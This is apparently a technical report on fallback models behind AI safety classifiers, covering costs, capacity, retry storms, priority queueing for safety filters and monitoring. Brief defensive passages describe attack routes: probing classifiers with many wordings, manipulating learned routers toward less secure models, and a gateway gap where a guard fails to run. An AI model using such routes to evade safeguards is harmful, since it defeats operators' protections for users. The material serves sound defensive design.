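Providers store a processed copy of a conversation, called a prompt cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at every turn. Each model needs its own copy. When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues put the price of reading from the cache at 10% of the normal input price, and of writing to it at 125% or 200%, depending on how long the copy lasts. At those prices, continuing a conversation of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) would cost as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens, and moving it to another model would cost as much as 125,000 or more.

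Anthropic refunds this extra cost automatically when its built-in fallback or its software library makes the switch. Developers who write their own retry get a credit code with most refusals. Anthropic accepts the code for five minutes, and only if the parts of the request that shape the prompt haven't changed. A service that holds blocked inputs for human review will often miss that deadline.

The refund doesn't reduce the computation. Opus 4.8 still has to process the conversation history before it can answer, so redirected requests from long conversations can use much more capacity than ordinary ones.

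Anthropic also uses billing to discourage repeated probing. At launch, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything, so someone trying to get past the classifier could test many wordings for free, limited only by the cap on requests. Anthropic has since started charging for refusals in biology and two other categories, which makes a search of thousands of attempts more expensive. However, a well-funded attacker can still afford it, and a cybersecurity refusal remains free if it comes before any output.

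### Passing on the conversation

A fallback model can answer a follow-up question reliably only if it receives the earlier messages. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this with 150 synthetic conversations. The user mentioned a fact at the start, such as a preference for Thai food, then talked about other things before asking the model to recall it. At that point, the test simulated a failure of the first provider and rerouted the request from GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

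Pandey and Singh ran the set five times, which gave 750 switches. The fallback model recalled the fact in 744 cases (99.2%) when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and in none when it forwarded only the last message. In the six failures with full history, the model had received the fact but left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

The zero follows from the test's design, because the model was never sent the fact it was asked to recall. Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway company Metriqual, present dropping the history as standard industry practice. But they also describe LiteLLM as forwarding the identical request to the next provider, and in the usual chat format that request already contains the whole conversation. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can use a history from another provider's model, but poor evidence that competing gateways lose it. The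 750 switches also came from the same 150 conversations, so the result is less precise than it would be with 750 independent switches.

The simulated failures were timeouts, server errors and rate limits, not guard blocks. After a guard block, the conversation history contains the text that triggered the guard, and the fallback model's own safeguards may react to it too. Removing the history could prevent this, but would also remove evidence that a request is innocent, or that a user has been building up to a harmful one over several messages.

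An early version of the test software kept all the conversation histories in one shared store. With 100 conversations running at once, the share of facts recalled fell to about 28%, because the fallback model was receiving fragments of other conversations. In a live service, the same bug could show one customer's messages to another.

### When the fallback model is full

Anthropic's design is weakest when the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit for that model. In either case, Anthropic skips the fallback and returns the original refusal. The response names a model that the application can try directly, but that model may still be unavailable. Listing another fallback model doesn't appear to help, because Anthropic moves down the list only when a classifier declines a request.

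Refusing the excess requests is still safer than sending them back to Fable 5, which would let attackers reach the strong model by flooding the weak one. Refusing also protects people who use Opus 4.8 directly. But the fallback's benefit to legitimate users then depends on its capacity.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and its guard blocks 2% of them. The fallback model gets 20 requests a second and can answer 40, twice the capacity it needs. The operator then installs a stricter classifier that blocks 10%. The fallback model now gets 100 requests a second, but it can still answer only 40, so the service refuses the other 60. If nearly all the traffic is legitimate, availability falls from about 100% to about 94%.

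| Block rate | Fallback capacity per second | Refused per second | Availability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | none | 20 | 98% |
| 2% | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 40 | 60 | 94% |
| 10% | 100 or more | 0 | 100% |

With the stricter classifier, the service refuses three times as many requests as it would with the old classifier and no fallback. So an operator who tightens the guard because a fallback makes wrong blocks less harmful has to enlarge the fallback first.

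Chance variation is a minor concern here. If blocks were independent, more than 40 would arrive in the same second only about twice a day. Changes that affect many users at once are more dangerous. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and undoing it would multiply them by almost seven. An attacker could cause a similar jump by adding guard-triggering text to a widely used template.

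#### How sticky routing adds load

The example treats each block as one redirected request, but sticky routing also sends the rest of the conversation to the fallback model. Let *b* be the chance that a message triggers a block. If blocks are independent, message number *t* stays on the strong model only if neither it nor any earlier message triggered one, which has probability (1 − *b*)^*t*. Averaged over a conversation of *n* messages, the share that goes to the fallback model is

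1 − (1 − *b*)[1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*] / (*nb*).

For 10-message conversations and a *b* of 2%, this comes to 10.4%. The fallback model would get about 104 requests a second instead of 20, which would overload it even with the original classifier.

In practice, blocks tend to cluster, because someone who asks one question about virology often asks several. This reduces the extra load from sticky routing, since the classifier would have blocked many of the later messages anyway. The share of conversations with at least one block gives a more reliable ceiling on the share of messages sent to the fallback model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch. If those sessions were no longer than average, sticky routing would have sent less than 5% of messages to the fallback model.

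#### Why spare capacity has to exist in advance

A capacity of 40 requests a second also depends on how long each answer takes. If each takes 10 seconds, the fallback model has to work on 400 at once. If redirected requests take 20 seconds because their conversations are longer, the same hardware can handle only 20 a second, which leaves no spare capacity in the original example.

Operators usually can't add capacity quickly enough to handle a sudden rise in refusals. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* that restarting a failed model server can take up to 10 minutes because the server has to reload the model. They studied hardware failures, but a new server also has to load the model before it can handle requests. At 60 refusals a second, 36,000 requests would be refused during a 10-minute wait.

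Qian and colleagues also report that graphics processors serving language models often run at 50 to 60% of capacity. Redirected requests could use the spare capacity, but operators keep it for surges from the model's direct users, and the two kinds of demand may peak together. API customers face a similar problem with rate limits, because a customer's background job on Opus 4.8 can use up the allowance needed for requests redirected from Fable 5.

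### Retry storms

Users and programs often retry after a failure. If each of the 60 refused requests in the example leads to three immediate retries, the fallback model gets up to 180 more attempts a second.

That figure assumes that new requests get all the available capacity and every retry fails. If retries are as likely to be served as new requests, they take some of that capacity, and more new requests need retries. For 60% of requests to fail all four attempts, each attempt must fail about 88% of the time (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6). The 40 answers a second are then 12% of all attempts, so the total is about 334 attempts a second, which is more than triple the load without retries for the same number of answers.

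If the application retries by sending the whole request to Fable 5 again, the model and its classifier have to process it each time. In biology, the customer may also pay for each refusal. Sending retries directly to the fallback model named in the response avoids this waste but puts all the retry load on the fallback.

Pandey and Singh ran into a retry storm while testing Google's Gemini as a fallback. Its free tier accepted 15 requests a minute, and 100 conversations switched to it at once. Each rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds, which could produce up to 3,000 attempts a minute. The gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

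Exponential backoff and jitter fixed the crashes. Backoff makes a program wait longer after each failure, in this case about 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds. Jitter adds a random delay of up to a second so that the programs don't all retry together.

Pandey and Singh call backoff "necessary and sufficient", but their reported runs also replaced Gemini with Claude. The five waits add up to at most 36 seconds, during which a limit of 15 requests a minute would let through no more than about 30 of the 100 conversations. Backoff can prevent a crash and help with a brief surge, but it doesn't add capacity. If a fallback model can handle 40 requests a second and a lasting rise in the block rate sends it 100, the service needs more capacity or fewer redirections.

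#### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone, a pattern Bronson and colleagues described in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Brooker (2021) quotes their view that the root cause is the feedback loop that sustains the failure, because many different events can trigger the same failure.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received five. Clients gave up on a request after five seconds and retried it up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for 10 minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it still hadn't recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later.

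The waiting times explain the difference. At 10 requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds. By then the program that sent it has given up and sent a new request, so the server spends its time on abandoned requests. If every attempt times out, five new requests a second can become 30 attempts a second. In a queue of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, and answers still arrive in time.

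The same calculation applies to the fallback model. Suppose the operator restores the old classifier and new redirected requests return to 20 a second. With three retries each, they can still produce 80 attempts a second, twice the capacity. The fallback model will recover if it rejects excess requests immediately and with little computation, but it may stay overloaded if it puts them in a long queue and works on requests that users have abandoned. A short queue is therefore safer, whatever order the service processes requests in.

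*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 such failures at 11 organizations and found that retries had sustained more than half. The resulting outages most often lasted four to 10 hours, and engineers usually had to turn away traffic to end them. The study drew mostly on public reports of severe incidents, so its figures don't show how often retries cause trouble in general.

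#### Limiting retries

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. In an example from AWS, five layers that each try three times can turn one request into 243. A fallback path may have three such layers: the application, a router and the provider's software library. If each tries three times, one request can become 27. AWS generally recommends retrying at only one layer.

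A limit on total retries also helps. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests a budget such as 60 retries a minute for each process, after which failures go straight back to the user. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota in current AWS software. Each retry takes tokens from the quota, and successful requests restore them. During a long outage, few requests succeed, so the quota runs down and most retries stop.

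A developer may have to build these limits for a fallback path. Libraries that retry after error codes won't retry Anthropic's refusals, because those arrive with a success code. A custom loop that retries refusals won't have the library's protections unless the developer adds them.

### The case against fallback paths

Many engineers would prefer not to have a fallback path. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes failover, which uses another copy of the same component, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism. Amazon almost never uses fallback. Its engineers found that fallback code runs so rarely that bugs can stay hidden for months or years, and that the code first runs when the system is already under strain from an emergency.

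In about 2001, a fallback path caused an outage at Amazon's online shop. The website displayed shipping speeds from a database that couldn't handle all the site's traffic, so each web server kept a cache of the data. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database, stopped too. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

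A fallback model can depend on the guard just as the database depended on the caches. In the example, the model can keep up with redirected requests only while the guard allows at least 96% of requests. If the model also serves customers directly, a surge of blocked requests could disrupt their service too, unless the operator limits how much redirected traffic the model accepts.

The main reply to Amazon's objection is that guards block legitimate requests every day. At 20 a second, the fallback path handles about 1.7 million requests a day, so ordinary bugs should show up quickly. Most of these requests arrive when the rest of the system is healthy. AWS recommends that teams who can't avoid a fallback run it in production as often as possible. AWS also asks why anyone would keep a worse mechanism in reserve instead of using the better one all the time. The operator has a good answer here,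 which is that the fallback model is less dangerous.

This reply is convincing for ordinary traffic but not for surges. Handling 20 requests a second every day is little evidence of what happens at 100. Amazon's direct database queries also worked until too many servers needed them at once. Google recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload, and an operator could do this with some of the fallback model's servers.

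Daily traffic also tests some parts of the fallback path much more than others. It may rarely reach a second fallback model, a subagent's retry or the code that resumes an interrupted answer. Even the main fallback route gets less use as guards improve. A small service that handles 10,000 requests a day and blocks 0.05% of them would redirect about five a day, so a bug that affects one redirected request in a thousand would appear about once every 200 days.

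Sending requests the guard hasn't checked down the same path recreates Amazon's original problem. If the guard fails completely and the service redirects everything, 1,000 requests a second reach a fallback model that can answer 40, and 96% of users get a refusal. Even if only 5% of guard calls time out, 50 unchecked requests a second join about 19 blocked ones, which is still more than the model can handle. A separate limit of 20 unchecked requests a second would leave enough room for the blocked ones, but the service would have to refuse the other 30.

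## Deciding who is served first when priorities change

When redirected inputs arrive faster than a secondary filter or fallback model can process them, some have to wait. The service can process them in order of arrival or rank them by priority. A priority is dynamic if the service sets or changes it while the system runs. The order matters because most redirected inputs have a time limit. If an input reaches its limit without a verdict, the service must fail open or closed.

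### What can set the priority

A service can rank inputs by risk score, customer class, urgency or time waited, and it can change the ranking as load changes.

The guard has usually produced a risk score already, but whether the most or least suspicious input should go first depends on what happens to inputs that time out. In the earlier example, a wrong refusal costs 10 and a harmful answer from the strong model costs 1,000. The second filter releases 95% of legitimate inputs and 10% of harmful ones. If unchecked inputs stay blocked, checking one that is harmful with probability *p* has an expected gain of

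9.5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*.

The gain is largest for the least suspicious inputs, so the filter should start with those. When *p* is above about 8.7%, the gain is negative and the filter shouldn't check the input. If unchecked inputs instead go through to the strong model, the expected gain is 900*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), and the filter should start with the most suspicious. An operator who changes the timeout rule may therefore have to reverse the queue. Releasing an unchecked input that the first guard blocked would make little sense, but a service might release one that the first guard couldn't decide on.

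Ranking by customer class favours people who pay more or have verified their identity. The service can authenticate a customer's class, whereas it has to estimate risk from text that an attacker may have written. But free users bear most of the delay, even though their inputs may be just as harmless.

Ranking by urgency favours inputs for which delay does the most damage. A request from an agent that has stopped halfway through a job might go ahead of a batch due the next morning. The service should infer urgency from the type of request, because users can label any request urgent.

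Processing time also matters. According to course notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, a standard rule for minimising the total cost of waiting is to multiply each class's waiting cost by the number of its requests the server can process per minute, and serve the class with the highest result first. In their example, one class costs $3 per unit of waiting time and the server can process 10 of its requests a minute, which gives 30. The other costs $5 but the server can process only five, which gives 25, so the $3 class goes first. By the same rule, a filter that takes 0.2 seconds on a short message and 2 seconds on a long document should check the message first unless each second of delay costs more than ten times as much for the document.

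The filter can check every input unless it is busy, in which case the service can stop accepting the lowest-ranked ones. Ranking inputs by how long they have waited favours those that others have overtaken.

### Starvation, priority inversion and ageing

Starvation happens when low-priority inputs wait indefinitely because higher-priority ones keep arriving. Suppose the first guard blocks a chemistry question from a student on the free plan, and the second filter always checks paying customers' inputs first. If paying customers keep that filter busy all afternoon, it never reaches the student's question.

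Priority inversion happens when a high-priority input waits for lower-priority work. Suppose the second filter receives an urgent request in Kinyarwanda and sends it to another model for translation. If the translation model handles all requests in order of arrival, the urgent request waits behind any overnight batch that arrived earlier.

Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers, has its own priority system for the requests it receives. Its documentation page *API Priority and Fairness* warns of priority inversions and deadlocks when a server sends a further request while handling the first and the priority system controls both requests. An older copy of the page gives the example of a server calling an outside program to approve a change, which resembles a guard calling a second filter. A filter could deadlock if it can handle four inputs at once and all four need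 another result from it, because none can finish until another does. Passing the original priority along with each further request reduces inversions, and separate capacity for those requests prevents this kind of deadlock.

Ageing raises an input's priority as it waits, which prevents starvation as long as the filter can keep up overall. Suppose a paying customer's input gains two points a second and a free user's gains one. After 10 seconds, the free user's input has 10 points and goes ahead of any paying customer's input that has waited less than 5 seconds. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) studies a variant in which the lower-priority class gains nothing at first. With a delay of 3 seconds, the free user's input would have 7 points after 10 seconds and would overtake only paying customers' inputs that had waited less than 3.5 seconds.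 The operator can adjust the delay as well as the rates to meet a waiting-time target.

### How long each class waits

In *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives average waits for a queue with one server and fixed priorities. The queue is non-preemptive, so the server finishes its current input even if a more important one arrives. The formulas assume that inputs arrive independently at random (a Poisson process).

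A class's load is the share of the server's time that its inputs need. The high-priority load is ρ₁ and the low-priority load is ρ₂. *R* is the average time the server still needs, when a new input arrives, to finish the one it is working on, counted as zero if the server is idle.

A high-priority input waits for the current check and for any high-priority inputs already in the queue. Those take ρ₁*W*₁ on average, so *W*₁ = *R* + ρ₁*W*₁. Solving for the wait gives

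*W*₁ = *R* / (1 − ρ₁).

A low-priority input also waits for the low-priority inputs ahead of it and for every high-priority input that arrives in the meantime. Its average wait is *W*₂ = *R* + ρ₁*W*₁ + ρ₂*W*₂ + ρ₁*W*₂, which simplifies to

*W*₂ = *R* / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)].

Suppose a second filter's checks take 0.5 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are much longer. *R* is then 0.5 seconds multiplied by the total load. If the high-priority load is 0.30 and the low-priority load is 0.50, *R* is 0.40 seconds. On average, high-priority inputs wait 0.40/0.70, or 0.57 seconds, and low-priority inputs wait 0.40/(0.70 × 0.20), or 2.9 seconds.

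If the high-priority load rises to 0.45, *R* becomes 0.475 seconds, high-priority inputs wait 0.86 seconds, and low-priority inputs wait about 17 seconds. The high-priority wait grows by only 0.3 seconds, but the low-priority wait becomes six times as long because the filter's spare capacity has fallen from 20% to 5%. At a high-priority load of 0.50, the filter has no spare capacity and the low-priority queue grows without limit.

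The increase from 0.30 to 0.45 takes only 18 more inputs a minute. An attacker with access to the high-priority class could send that many and make the filter almost useless to everyone else. Limits on each account, including those of paying or verified customers, would help.

A larger pool of filters reduces the waits. The Technion notes include a version of the formula for several identical servers. With four filters and four times the traffic, the surge raises the average wait for high-priority inputs from 0.11 to 0.20 seconds. Low-priority inputs wait far less than with a single filter, but the surge still increases their average wait almost eightfold, from 0.53 to 4.1 seconds.

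#### What a 5-second limit does

An average wait of 17 seconds is far longer than a 5-second timeout. Under the same assumptions, the share of low-priority inputs that wait more than 5 seconds would rise from about 20% before the surge to about 70% during it. For high-priority inputs, the share would stay below 1%. During the surge, an input's priority therefore largely determines whether the filter checks it in time.

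These figures are for a filter that still checks inputs after they have expired. If the filter discards expired inputs instead, it has more time for the rest, and far fewer of those time out.

Fixed priority can still cause fewer timeouts overall than treating everyone equally. If the single filter handled inputs in order of arrival during the surge, the average wait would be 9.5 seconds, and about 58% of all inputs would wait more than 5 seconds. With fixed priority, about 37% would wait that long, nearly all of them low-priority. An operator who wants to give the most people an answer in time might therefore choose fixed priority, even though it looks less fair.

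A new ranking also can't shorten one class's average wait without lengthening another's. This follows from Leonard Kleinrock's conservation law, which Virtamo presents. If the operator multiplies each class's average wait by its load and adds the results, the total is the same under every ranking. In the example, the total is 1.6 before the surge and about 9.0 during it. To reduce the total, the operator needs more filters, faster checks or fewer inputs.

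### Why ageing can fail near capacity

Ageing helps least against starvation during a surge, although it seems a natural remedy. The table compares three rules for the same filter. Under ageing, high-priority inputs earn points twice as fast as low-priority ones.

| Rule | High / low wait before the surge | High / low wait during the surge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Order of arrival | 2.0 s / 2.0 s | 9.5 s / 9.5 s |
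| Fixed priority | 0.57 s / 2.9 s | 0.86 s / 17 s |
| Ageing | 1.4 s / 2.4 s | 6.4 s / 12.3 s |

Ageing keeps both average waits well under the 5-second limit before the surge, but both exceed it during the surge. Ageing shortens the low-priority wait from 17 to 12.3 seconds, which helps few users if they give up after 5 seconds. It also puts at risk most of the inputs that fixed priority would have protected.

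Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, prove in general that as load approaches capacity, ageing makes every class's average wait grow without limit, whereas fixed priority does this only to the lowest class. With ageing, waits near capacity become inversely proportional to the rates at which the classes earn priority, so a class that earns it twice as fast as another waits half as long.

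Oz and colleagues, writing about hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, simulated three classes of patients under ageing, where a patient's priority rises with waiting time. At 70% of capacity, all three queues were short. When more low-priority patients arrived and load rose to 99.9%, all three grew. After the simulation switched to fixed priority, the two higher classes' queues became short again and only the lowest class's queue stayed long.

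One proposal is to make the higher classes earn priority much faster as load approaches capacity. This works almost like fixed priority against the lowest class, while ageing still operates among the others. A filter could do the same, switching when spare capacity falls below a set level. But the model used for the proposal has a single server, and its patients never leave before treatment. Inputs with a 5-second limit do leave the queue, so an operator would have to find the right switching point by testing.

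### How WeChat decides what to drop

*Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes DAGOR, the priority system that WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, uses to choose which requests to drop when one of its services is overloaded. At the time, DAGOR had been running for five years, and WeChat consisted of more than 3,000 services on over 20,000 machines.

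Dropping requests at random works badly because one user action may need several calls to all succeed. If an overloaded service rejects half its calls and an action needs two of them, only a quarter of actions succeed. Agents that need a verdict for every action have the same problem. If a second filter drops 10% of its checks at random, a job with 20 actions has a 12% chance of getting all its verdicts. If the filter instead drops all the checks for 10% of jobs, the other 90% can finish.

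DAGOR gives each request two priorities when it arrives, and every further call the request triggers inherits them. The first comes from a ranked list of user actions. Logging in has the highest priority, and payments rank above messages because payment outages drew 100 times as many complaints as similar messaging outages. Actions missing from the list get the lowest priority. The second priority breaks ties between users doing the same thing. DAGOR computes it from the user's account number with a formula that changes every hour, so a user gets fairly consistent service within the hour and a bad ranking doesn't last.

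Each server checks its load every second or every 2,000 requests, whichever comes first. If requests have waited more than 20 milliseconds on average, the server is considered overloaded and raises the lowest priority it accepts, aiming to admit 5% fewer requests in the next period. When it isn't overloaded, it lowers this threshold more slowly than it raised it. It also sends the threshold to the services that call it, so that they can reject requests below it before sending them.

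WeChat also tried basing the tie-breaking priority on the login session. When users couldn't get through, they logged out and back in, which gave them a new priority and sometimes better service. The extra logins added to the overload. A filter that gives every new conversation a fresh priority would similarly encourage users to start new conversations, so attaching the priority to the account is better.

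WeChat also used to let the developers of individual services adjust priorities, but stopped because the settings were hard to manage across teams and prone to error. A central list of priorities would probably suit a fallback path too, especially if different teams run the guard, the second filter and the fallback model.

DAGOR's design is more useful for keeping a filter responsive than for deciding which inputs are too dangerous to leave unchecked. It does not inspect requests for harmful content, and a dropped message usually does less damage than an unchecked agent action.

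### Reserving a minimum for each class

An operator can promise each class a minimum share of capacity as well as ranking the classes. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, tested this on requests to a language model. The study measured whether answers met their deadlines, not whether a safety filter caught harmful inputs. The trusted part of the system, which Tsai calls a guard, is a scheduler that does not check what requests are about.

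Companies increasingly use machine learning to predict how long requests will take and to decide which ones to accept. If the predictions are wrong, a customer who has paid for fast service may not get it. Tsai treats the learned component's output as a suggestion and uses ordinary code to enforce the customer's entitlement.

The code works as follows:

1. It determines the customer's class from an authenticated identity, such as a signed token, before any learned component runs.
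2. Each second, it sets aside a fixed number of requests for the protected class, which no other class can use.
3. It sends accepted protected requests to the model before all others, without interrupting requests already running.

The learned component can suggest delaying a protected request, but the scheduler ignores the suggestion as long as the customer is within the reserved number.

#### What the tests found

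Tsai ran a language model on two V100 graphics processors and gave the learned component four levels of prediction error, with 10 runs at each. The scheduler accepted all 2,880 protected requests, and none missed the 1.82-second deadline. Without the scheduler, 86% to 94% were late, depending on the level of error.

Other runs tested parts of the design separately. When the scheduler accepted the same requests but processed them in order of arrival, 71% of the protected ones were late, so priority was essential in that test. A single limit on all requests also failed, with 75% of the protected requests late, because other customers used up the allowance. A fixed limit for each class worked as well as Tsai's scheduler, so operators whose requests are of similar length may need only that.

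Giving protected requests priority inside the model's serving software also worked when the deadline was loose. As Tsai tightened the deadline from 1.1 to 0.9 seconds, the share of protected requests that were late rose from 15% to 46% with this method but stayed at zero with the scheduler. The serving software couldn't interrupt ordinary requests it had already accepted, so protected ones had to wait.

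#### A wrong label

Tsai also tested a gateway for Kubernetes that orders requests by a priority label. Five protected requests all met their deadlines when they had the high-priority label. When Tsai swapped the labels to imitate a faulty router, all five were late.

This was a single run of each condition with simulated models, and Tsai didn't run the new scheduler on the same gateway. The test shows that the gateway followed whatever label it received, but five requests are too few to show how often such faults occur. Tsai's scheduler should resist this fault because it takes the class from the authenticated identity, but it will protect the wrong customer if that identity is wrong.

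#### The limits of the guarantee

No scheduler can guarantee service that the hardware can't provide. When Tsai reserved more requests than the processors could handle, 69% of the protected requests were late. In another run, a change that cut throughput by 62% left only three of 120 protected requests on time. With fewer requests reserved, every accepted request was on time, but the scheduler rejected 83% of the requests.

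Tsai gives an upper limit on how long a protected request can take:

longest service time × (1 + reserved requests ÷ requests the model can run at once).

The division rounds up to a whole number because the reserved requests run in groups. Before that, a protected request may have to wait for one running request to finish. In the main test, the longest service time was taken as 0.66 seconds, the reserve was six, and the model could run four requests at once. This gives a limit of 0.66 × 3, or 1.98 seconds, which is longer than the 1.82-second deadline. The test had zero late requests, but the formula didn't guarantee that. With a reserve of four, the limit would have been 1.32 seconds, as long as capacity held and protected requests didn't accumulate from one second to the next.

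The evidence is also fairly limited. At one level of error, none of the ten runs failed, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. On recorded real traffic with sudden bursts, the scheduler rejected a third of the protected requests because they exceeded the reserve, although every accepted one finished on time. When some requests were much longer than others, counting requests was not enough, and 62% of the accepted protected requests were late. Tsai's alternative, counting tokens, let every accepted request finish on time but meant rejecting the longest ones.

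#### Applying a reserve to a filter

The queueing argument also applies to a safety filter, which has limited capacity and a deadline too. In the earlier example, the operator could reserve time for low-priority inputs by accepting high-priority inputs only up to a load of 0.30. During the surge, a third of the high-priority inputs would exceed that limit. If the service sent them straight to a fallback model, the low-priority wait would stay at about 2.9 seconds.

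If the service instead moved the excess into the low-priority queue, inputs there would wait about 14 seconds, because the filter would still be 95% busy. Tsai found a related tradeoff. When the excess was given a lower priority, the share of protected requests that got no timely answer fell from 35% to 5% with a loose deadline, but more of the reserved requests were late with a tight one. An operator with a short timeout should therefore send the excess to the fallback model if it has the capacity.

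Authentication can show that an input comes from a hospital with a contract, but not that the input is harmless. It is therefore reasonable to use identity to decide who gets a share of the filter's time, but the filter's verdict should still depend on the input. If inputs include long documents, the reserve should be measured in tokens or processing time. Otherwise, a few long documents could use up a whole class's share.

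### Manipulating a learned router

Tsai assumes that a learned component may be wrong. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attempts to make it wrong. They tested four learned routers, which choose between a stronger and a weaker model for each request, and found that text added to a request could change the choice. This could raise costs, worsen answers, or send harmful requests to a less secure model. The routers were most vulnerable to attacks that raised costs, and one router chose the attacker's preferred model every time on nearly all the test sets.

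These routers chose models by expected quality and price, not by risk, but a learned component that sets priorities from a request's text would probably have a similar weakness. An attacker might get a harmful input sent to wherever the checks are weakest, or get so many ordinary inputs classed as high priority that the other requests in the queue are never served.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, also called RerouteGuard, examines requests before they reach the router. It detected over 99% of existing attacks, with an average false-positive rate below 2.5%. But at 2.5%, it would wrongly flag about 25,000 legitimate requests a day in the million-request example, more than the original guard blocks by mistake. An operator might therefore respond to a flag by ignoring the router's choice and using a fixed default, which would inconvenience legitimate users much less than a refusal.

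Fixed rules can also limit what a manipulated router can do. For example, if the guard blocks an input for biology, ordinary code can restrict the router to models approved for blocked biology requests. The router might still choose poorly among them, but it couldn't send the input back to the strong model.

The guard on the chosen model also has to run. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, the documentation for a gateway called AISIX, describes a case in which it doesn't. An operator can attach a guard to one model and also put that model in a group. If a user addresses the group and the router picks that model, the guard doesn't run unless the operator also attaches it to the group. A fallback model that passed its safety tests when called directly could therefore receive redirected inputs without a guard.

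### Choosing between the rules

The rules differ mainly in who bears the cost of a surge:

| Rule | Fairness | Safety | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The lowest class can starve | Important checks continue, but low-priority inputs may get none | High for the top class, poor for the lowest |
| Ageing | Every class gets a turn while capacity lasts | Important checks can also time out in a surge | Good at moderate load, poor near capacity |
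| Priority from a learned score | Depends on the model's errors | Responds to the content, but attackers may manipulate it | Poor, because the score can change with the wording |
| Reserved minimum | Each class keeps a promised share | One class's surge can't take all the checks | Good while capacity holds and demand stays within the reserve |

Combining several rules is likely to work better than relying on any single one. An operator could reserve a minimum share of capacity for each authenticated class and use ageing within each class, raising an input's priority the longer it waits, so that nobody waits indefinitely at moderate load. A risk score could then decide the order only among inputs that have waited about equally long, so that a manipulated score would do less damage.

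The operator also has to decide which goals come first when they conflict. Kubernetes' *KEP-1040*, the design document for its priority system, ranks protection from overload first, fairness between customers second and total work done third. The same order makes sense for a second filter, since a fair queue is of little use if every input in it times out. For agent actions that could cause serious harm, though, the operator should add the condition that an action never skips the check because its priority is low.

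## Testing and monitoring the whole system

A service can have good rules for every component and still fail because a developer forgot the fallback on one retry path or a router attached the wrong priority. Before approving a design, a reviewer should ask for measurements from the whole service and compare them with limits the operator set in advance. The reviewer should also ask what happened when the operator deliberately broke each part and when testers sent harmful inputs down every route.

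Setting the limits before seeing the results matters because a team can otherwise easily choose limits that its preferred version passes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced its customer-support assistant in 2026. One configuration matched the old assistant's F1 score at choosing actions such as refunds, but exceeded the limit on false positives. Airbnb deployed a version with a slightly lower F1 score that stayed within the limit.

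### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests answered (availability) | Legitimate requests with a usable answer in time ÷ all legitimate requests | Logs and a labelled sample |
| Answered by the intended model | Legitimate requests that the requested model answered in time ÷ all legitimate requests | Logs and a labelled sample |
| Let through unchecked | Requests that went ahead without a verdict ÷ all requests | Logs of missing verdicts |
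| Harmful requests answered | Harmful test inputs that got harmful help from any model ÷ all harmful test inputs | Tests of the complete path |
| Waiting time by priority class | Median, 99th percentile and share past the time limit, for each class | Timestamps |

For agents, the operator should count unchecked actions as well as unchecked requests, because one request can lead to many actions.

A person labels each sampled request by deciding whether it was legitimate and whether the answer was usable. In the example of a million requests a day, the guard blocks 20,930, about 95% of them legitimate. Labelling a random sample of 400 blocked requests would measure that share to within about 2 percentage points. An automated judge can label larger samples, but the operator has to check its accuracy first. Airbnb compared each judge's labels with those of human experts before using the judge.

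Services need to measure waiting times separately for each class of user because an overall figure can hide long waits for a whole group. Airbnb required 90% of replies to arrive within 10 seconds, and Zhao and colleagues report that 90% arrived within 6.5 seconds. The slowest 1% took more than 10.4 seconds. If a service had the same requirement and free users sent 8% of its requests, it could make every free user wait longer than 10 seconds and still meet the requirement.

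The operator also has to time each request from start to finish. The 99th-percentile times for Airbnb's four stages added up to 12.2 seconds, but the 99th-percentile time for the complete reply was 10.4 seconds, because the same request is rarely slow at every stage.

### What a single uptime figure hides

Uptime usually measures how often servers respond without an error, so Anthropic's refusals, answers from a fallback model and Azure's unfiltered answers all count as successes. A service could report 100% uptime on a day when it refused thousands of legitimate requests, sent thousands more to a weaker model and answered others without filtering them.

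If the guard crashes on a fail-open service, uptime doesn't change. Response times may even improve, because requests no longer wait for a verdict.

Availability figures that combine customers and models hide differences between them. *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's status page, includes the caveat that its availability figures cover all customer tiers, models and error types together. One customer's availability may be quite different.

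Fallback can also make an outage hard to see. In July 2026, GitHub automatically rerouted traffic to reduce the impact of intermittent errors from the provider of GPT-5.3-Codex (GitHub, 2026). GitHub disclosed the problem while it was happening, but a customer who monitored only successful responses would not have noticed from that data that another model answered some requests. Tracking the share of requests answered by the intended model would have shown a drop.

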